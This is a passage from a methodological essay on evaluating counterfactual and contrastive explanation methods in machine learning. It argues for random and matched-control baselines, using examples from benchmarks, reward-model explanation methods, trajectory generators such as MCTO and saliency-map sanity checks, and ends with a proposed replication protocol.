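Even the smallest distance may not determine which features an explanation contains. For one tissue sample, the two exact methods found counterfactuals with the same total change of eight points. One raised the score for the appearance of the nucleoli, while the other left that score alone and raised the score for the uniformity of cell shape further. Each method returns whichever of the closest solutions its search finds first. A reader would therefore learn about different features depending on the method, and the distance gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

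### A benchmark without a random method

The *CEL* benchmark, published in July 2026, includes 14 methods and 18 datasets but no random baseline. The paper describes DiCE, one of the methods, as optimisation-based and doesn't mention DiCE's random algorithm.

No method was best at everything. Among those that explain single predictions of a classifier, CADEX found the closest counterfactuals and DiCE changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE almost always reached the target class and produced counterfactuals that were probable given the data. CCHVAE took 12 seconds on average, while CEGP took 474. Methods that look for one rule for a whole dataset had more trouble. One of them, AReS, reached the target class in 17% of cases on the census data.

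These results let people choose between the methods, but they don't show how difficult each task was. Most methods for single predictions reached the target class every time, but a random method could come close to that. Even if only 5% of randomly drawn inputs belong to the target class, the chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so a random method with 100 attempts would succeed 99.4% of the time. Its counterfactuals might be very distant or unrealistic, so the success rate needs to appear alongside the other measures.

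How close a random method can get depends heavily on the number of features. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the input space is divided into 1,000 equal cells, each cell is about 0.03 wide with two features and 0.9 wide with 64. A thousand random inputs can therefore cover the two-feature space quite densely but leave the 64-feature space almost empty. CEL includes artificial datasets with two features and images of digits with 64. A complicated search may add little on the artificial datasets and a great deal on the digits, as the film and text datasets would also suggest. An average over all the datasets would hide this difference, so a random baseline would be most useful if the benchmark reported it separately for each one.

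CEL already provides most of what such a baseline would need. All methods use the same trained models, train-test split, and measures. Someone could add two random methods, one that changes a single feature at a time and one that redraws the entire input, and give them the same number of attempts.

### Rewriting answers for language reward models

Random changes are harder to use as a control when the input is text. Suppose a reward model scores the answer "Restart the router, wait thirty seconds and reconnect", and researchers want to know whether it rewards politeness. They use a language model to write a more polite version and compare the two scores. As a control, they replace a few random words in the original, which might produce "Restart the violin, wait thirty seconds and reconnect". The score will probably fall, but the answer is now incorrect, barely makes sense, and is worded unlike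 anything people normally write. If the polite version scores higher than this damaged one, the reward model may just be scoring sensible answers above nonsense.

A better control is an unguided rewrite, in which the same language model changes about as many words in the answer but is not instructed to make it more polite. Both versions will then read well. If both gain half a point, the gain probably comes from the rewriting, not the politeness.

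This control would suit the contrastive explanations of language reward models that researchers proposed in 2024. The method starts with two answers to the same question, one of which the reward model prefers. A language model rewrites the answers to change particular attributes chosen in advance. Comparing the rewrites that reverse the preference with those that don't gives an idea of which attributes the reward model is sensitive to. Suppose 30% of the rewrites for clarity reverse the preference. If 25% of unguided rewrites also do, most of the reversals would have happened without any attention to clarity.

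RATE, another method from 2024, deals with the side effects of rewriting directly. A language model that shortens an answer may also correct its spelling or make its tone more formal. RATE therefore rewrites each answer twice. To measure the effect of length on the score of a long answer $y$, it first produces a short version and then lengthens that version again. The estimated effect, averaged over many answers, is

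$$R(\mathrm{long}(\mathrm{short}(y))) - R(\mathrm{short}(y))$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score.

Suppose a long answer full of spelling mistakes scores 4. A short rewrite with correct spelling loses half a point for its length but gains a point for its spelling, so it scores 4.5. Comparing these two scores would suggest that the reward model prefers short answers. A second rewrite restores the length, keeps the correct spelling and scores 5. The long rewrite scores 0.5 more than the short one, which is the true effect of length in this example.

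The language model has rewritten both texts in this comparison, so RATE doesn't need a separate unguided rewrite to remove side effects that they share. The correction fails if the side effects depend on the direction of the change. For instance, if lengthening an answer also tends to add factual errors, RATE will count the penalty for those errors as an effect of length. RATE also measures the effect of an attribute chosen in advance, so it can't show whether that attribute explains more than a randomly chosen one would.

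RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, has to find the feature as well as test it. A feature must pass two tests, one that adds it to an answer and one that removes it, which gives some protection against side effects. If every rewrite improved the style and raised the score, adding the feature would have the expected result but removing it would not.

Irrelevant features can still pass both tests by luck. If any rewrite is equally likely to raise or lower a score, and only the direction counts, an irrelevant feature has a one-in-four chance of passing. A search that tried ten such features for the same pair of answers would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that passed. Researchers could measure the actual rate by randomly assigning each pair features proposed for unrelated pairs, then running the same two tests with the same number of attempts.

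## What a fair baseline must hold constant

Neural networks learned much more about the reward function from MCTO's CTEs than from Random's, but optimisation is only one of several differences between the two generators. MCTO's counterfactuals start earlier in the episode, are less than half as long, and exclude actions that the policy almost never takes. MCTO also chooses among many candidates and needs several hundred times as much computing time as Random. Wehner and colleagues tuned MCTO for informativeness and then compared the generators on that same score. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

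Matched controls can separate them. A matched control is a baseline that equals the tested method in every respect except the one under test.

| Matched control | What it holds constant | What the remaining gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions from MCTO's start states | Start state and length | Choice of actions |
| Unselected policy rollouts | Use of the policy, as in DaC | Selection among candidates |
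| Best-of-N random selection | Computing time and quality value | Guided construction of trajectories |
| MCTO with shuffled weights | Search and computing time | Choice of weights |
| MCTO's trajectories, unpaired | Trajectories and their rewards | Pairing |

### Unequal tuning

Wehner and colleagues tuned the stopping probability of Random, their "weak baseline", only for quality value, and varying it changed that value by less than 0.04. For MCTO and DaC, they also tuned the criterion weights for informativeness, keeping the best of 30 sets.

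Keeping the best of 30 results raises a score even when the differences are mostly luck. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of 30 lies about two standard deviations above the average. If informativeness had a standard deviation of 0.04 across the sets of weights, the best set would score about 0.08 above the average, roughly MCTO's lead over DaC. Part of this gain would be real, because some weights are better than others, but the rest would disappear with new CTEs.

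MCTO may have benefited more from this tuning than DaC. The main text gives one set of weights as the most informative for both generators. According to the appendix, this set was the best for MCTO on the contrastive task, but DaC's best set on that task had a weight of 0.66 on Proximity instead of 0.98. If DaC ran with the weights in the main text, it used MCTO's best set rather than its own. In the thesis, Wehner used each generator's own best set and noted that the methods therefore "did not optimise for the same target".

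Random has no weights, but one could tune its stopping probability and its choice of start states for informativeness. A stopping probability of 0.36 would produce trajectories of about 2.8 steps, roughly as short as MCTO's. Wehner's plot of Random's quality value for probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5 indicates that this change would have lowered the value by almost nothing. It might well have improved Random's informativeness, since two thirds of the combined test set comes from MCTO and DaC, whose trajectories are shorter.

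### Equal computing time

In the time MCTO takes to produce one CTE, Random can produce about 370. Best-of-N random selection would use this time to draw many random CTEs and keep the one with the highest quality value. Since both methods optimise for the quality value, comparing them would show whether guiding each trajectory's construction with a tree search is worthwhile.

The number of draws would be lower than 370 once scoring is included, because Random doesn't calculate quality values. On the other hand, some of Random's 0.04 seconds may be set-up time that a best-of-N generator would need only once per episode. MCTO completes and scores roughly 2,100 simulations in 14.86 seconds, or one every 7 milliseconds. The simplest solution is to run both generators for the same time on the same machine and set N to the number of draws completed in that time.

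The exact number of draws matters little. For a normal distribution, the best of 370 draws lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 185 lies about 2.7 above. MCTO's average quality value is 0.34 higher than Random's, so best-of-370 selection would match MCTO if the quality values of random CTEs from the same episode had a standard deviation of about 0.12. The reported standard deviation for Random is 0.37, but this includes the variation from drawing new weights for each CTE. Wehner and colleagues do not report the standard deviation for fixed weights, which must be smaller.

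Calibrating the weights also takes time. At the reported speed, generating 1,000 CTEs with each of the 30 sets of weights would have taken MCTO about 124 hours, compared with four hours for the final 1,000. This would matter little if the same weights worked for every reward function and every recipient, but Wehner and colleagues recommend calibrating them for each user.

The same problem arises when a generator needs training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four ways of generating counterfactuals for an agent that moves bikes between stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. GANterfactual-RL took about 50,000 seconds to train but then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond. RACCER needed no training but took 191 seconds per counterfactual. GANterfactual-RL therefore takes less total time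 only if more than about 260 explanations are needed.

All four methods explained the same 100 states, so the differences between them cannot come from the choice of states. But Gajcin and colleagues included no random baseline, which makes some of the results hard to judge. For example, all of RACCER's counterfactuals were plausible, compared with 82% of GANterfactual-RL's. RACCER only considers states that the simulated scheme can actually reach, so random actions in the same simulation should also produce only plausible states.

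Equal budgets have a precedent in research on neural architecture search, where an algorithm looks for a good neural network design. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar gave random search a comparable budget and found that it did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method, on two standard benchmarks. When random search does this well, the range of designs being searched may explain much of the performance. Likewise, MCTO could succeed partly because it considers mainly short trajectories of actions that the policy might take.

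### Start states, length and actions

To test MCTO's choice of actions, one can keep the start state and length of each MCTO counterfactual but draw the actions at random. Any advantage MCTO has over this baseline must come from the actions.

This control also allows a comparison with the best possible choice. The player can walk in four directions, interact in four directions or stand still. These nine actions give $9 + 81 + 729 = 819$ sequences of up to three actions. At 7 milliseconds each, a computer could score all of them from a given start state in about six seconds. MCTO's counterfactuals average 2.76 steps, so for many of them one could check whether the search missed a better sequence of the same length.

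Random actions may be a poor comparison for DaC because DaC follows the policy. A better control is DaC without selection, run from a single randomly drawn state. Comparing this control with DaC shows how much choosing among about 70 candidates helps. If start states and lengths are also equal, the difference between the control and Random mainly shows how much it helps to follow the policy instead of acting randomly.

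*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) uses a baseline of this kind. The method trains a policy to find action sequences that earn more reward than the original without differing much from it. The baseline is the policy before this additional training. The method and the baseline generate the same number of counterfactuals for each original trajectory, and the main measure is how often at least one earns more reward than the original.

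In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the baseline succeeded on 61% of the test trajectories when the environment stayed the same, and the main version of the method succeeded on 81%. A large majority of the method's successes might therefore have been possible without further optimisation. When Dong and colleagues weighed the gain in reward against the size of the change in actions, the main version beat the baseline in only 38% of cases. That share rose to 94% when they trained and tested the agents under three different strengths of gravity.

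Another version of the method succeeded for 31% of the trajectories, about half as often as the baseline. This version had to set both engine controls to zero whenever the spacecraft was moving slowly sideways, a restriction the baseline did not have. A matched control would run the original policy under the same restriction.

The main version had an advantage in this experiment because the baseline policy stopped training after 3,000 steps. Training the baseline policy longer on reward alone might also have produced better trajectories. An additional control with the same amount of training as the main version, but no penalty for changing the actions, would show how much of the improvement comes from the additional training.

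### When matching removes part of the effect

Giving a control MCTO's start states can make MCTO look less useful than it is, because finding a good start state may be its main contribution. Suppose an experiment produced these correlations:

| | Random actions | MCTO's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random start state | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| MCTO's start state | 0.50 | 0.60 |

MCTO's total advantage is 0.30, but a control with the same start states would reduce it to 0.10. The other two thirds of the advantage comes from the start states, which MCTO also found by searching, so this comparison alone would understate how much the search contributes.

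Matching the length also helps the control. In the invented burning-building example, MCTO's best counterfactual was a single step in which the player rescued a person. A control that starts in the same state and also stops after one step makes the same rescue one time in nine. Its odds are this good only because MCTO has already found where to start and when to stop.

Whether to match the start states therefore depends on the question. Someone deciding between MCTO and Random should compare them as they are, apart from tuning. A researcher who wants to know why MCTO works needs all four cells of the table, including the one where MCTO searches from random start states.

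Another useful baseline would choose start states by a simple rule, such as starting early in the episode, as MCTO tends to do. If random actions scored 0.48 from states drawn at random from the first half of the episode, most of the benefit of MCTO's start states would be available without any search.

### Weights and pairing

Shuffling the weights tests whether it matters which criterion gets which weight. MCTO searches as usual, but Validity might get the weight of 0.30 that belongs to Realisticness. The test needs several shuffles because some make almost no difference, such as one that only swaps Validity and Proximity, which both have a weight of 0.98 in the main text.

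If networks learned just as much with shuffled weights, the choice of weights would not matter, but the criteria could still be useful because every shuffled version still rewards all six. To test the criteria, MCTO could maximise a meaningless score, such as a random number assigned to each combination of start state and actions. The amount of search would stay the same, and any advantage over Random would have to come from other parts of the procedure, such as the exclusion of unlikely actions.

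The unpaired control tests the idea behind counterfactual explanations, that people learn more from two trajectories with the same start state than from two unrelated ones. Its simplest version pairs each of MCTO's original trajectories with a counterfactual from a different CTE and recalculates the difference in reward. The network still receives the same trajectories and individual rewards, but the two trajectories in a pair no longer share a start state.

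Wehner speculates that people would learn more from CTEs than from single trajectories, because the single and contrastive tasks seemed to help each other when he trained the networks. He proposes a user study in which one group sees MCTO's CTEs and another sees twice as many single trajectories, so that both groups see the same number of trajectories. The single trajectories should come from the same CTEs. If they all came from the policy, the second group would never see the unusual behaviour that counterfactuals contain, and the study couldn't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of content.

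In 2021, Keane and colleagues described five deficits in the evaluation of counterfactual methods, including a lack of tests with users. The proposed study responds to this wider criticism, but it has no group that sees random CTEs. It could therefore show that people learn from MCTO's explanations, but not whether they would learn as much from random ones.

### Random explanations and randomised models

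The Random baseline selects its examples by chance but labels them with the real reward function. Other tests keep the explanation method and randomise the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) developed such tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a classifier.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares a trained network's saliency maps with those it produces after its weights are randomised. One version of the test randomises the whole network, either at once or layer by layer, and another randomises a single layer and leaves the others unchanged. The paper's simplest example is the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. A gradient-based explanation of this function consists of the two weights, so it changes whenever they do. If a method's explanations stay the same when the weights are randomised, they can't reveal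 what the network has learned.

A related test trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both tests and reports that two established methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Such maps can still look convincing, for example because they trace the outlines of objects.

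Researchers have continued to use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both to models that locate objects in pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a newer type of image classifier and took the low similarity between the maps from before and after as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. This inference seems too strong, because a method that converted the weights into meaningless noise would also produce a different map for every set of weights.

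The map can also change for other reasons. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified during back-propagation responded to randomisation. It also suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Some of the change could therefore be noise, which would make the test easier to pass.

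For CTEs, the equivalent test would replace $R_\theta$ with a randomly initialised network and run MCTO again with the same policy. The rewards shown in the CTEs would change, so the test should compare which trajectories MCTO chooses. Only Validity and Realisticness measure differences in reward directly, and they carry about 30% of the total weight in the set given in the main text. If MCTO chose nearly the same start states and actions for a random reward function, its choices would depend mostly on the policy and the layout of the building. The CTEs could still be informative because of their reward labels, but MCTO would not be selecting trajectories that show what is distinctive about $R_\theta$.

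In 2018, Hooker and colleagues used a control closer to Random. They removed the pixels that a saliency method ranked as most important, retrained the classifier on the altered pictures and measured how far its accuracy fell. A good ranking should cause a large fall. They also removed the same number of pixels at random, and several widely used methods did no better than this random removal. Retraining was important for a fair comparison, because a classifier that has never seen pictures with missing pixels may fail on them even if those pixels were irrelevant.

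### A protocol for repeating the 2024 experiment

A fair repeat of the experiment would need eight conditions: MCTO, the original Random, a version of Random tuned for informativeness, and the five matched controls.

1. *Tune equally.* Each generator with adjustable settings gets the same number of trial settings. The researchers choose among them by informativeness, using CTEs that play no further part in the experiment.

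2. *Generate independent batches.* The researchers run the policy for ten new batches of 1,000 episodes and give every generator the same episodes. Differences between easy and difficult episodes then largely cancel out.

3. *Train on different numbers of CTEs.* For each batch and condition, they train networks on 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 CTEs and plot the results as a learning curve.

4. *Test on new trajectories.* All networks predict rewards for the same trajectories, which come from a source that supplied none of the training data.

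5. *Repeat with other reward functions.* The researchers fit several new reward functions and go through the same steps for each. Otherwise the results may only apply to one noisy function.

The independent batches matter because the ten networks in the original experiment all learned from the same 800 CTEs. Suppose correlations vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 between batches and 0.03 between networks trained on the same batch. With one batch and ten networks, the standard error of the average correlation is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.03^2/10} \approx 0.051$. With ten batches and one network per batch, it is $\sqrt{(0.05^2 + 0.03^2)/10} \approx 0.018$. Both designs train ten networks, but the second is almost three times as precise.

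For each reward function, MCTO would need about 41 hours to generate its 10,000 CTEs. The version with shuffled weights and the version with best-of-N selection would each take as long, while the other conditions are fast or reuse MCTO's trajectories. The total would be about 124 hours, as long as the original search for MCTO's weights.

Learning curves are necessary because the value of optimisation may depend on how many explanations the recipient sees. Careful selection could help a lot with 25 examples but very little with 800, when even random examples cover most situations. Results for small sets are more relevant to people, who can't study hundreds of CTEs. But a network could learn from more than 9,000 random CTEs in the time MCTO needs for 25, so the baselines should also include a random set of that size.

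The main result should be the difference in correlation between two conditions, with a 95% confidence interval calculated across batches. Suppose MCTO leads tuned Random by an average of 0.08 across ten batches, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The interval then runs from about 0.04 to 0.12. This would be good evidence of some advantage, but if the researchers had decided beforehand that only a gain of at least 0.05 was worthwhile, they could not yet be sure the advantage was that large.

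The result would count against optimising for the quality value if MCTO and best-of-N selection both beat tuned Random by less than the 0.05 threshold, with both intervals entirely below it. If best-of-N selection cleared the threshold but MCTO beat best-of-N selection by less than 0.05, the result would count only against the tree search. A difference with an interval from −0.02 to 0.15 would not be statistically significant, but that would not settle either question, and the researchers would need more batches.
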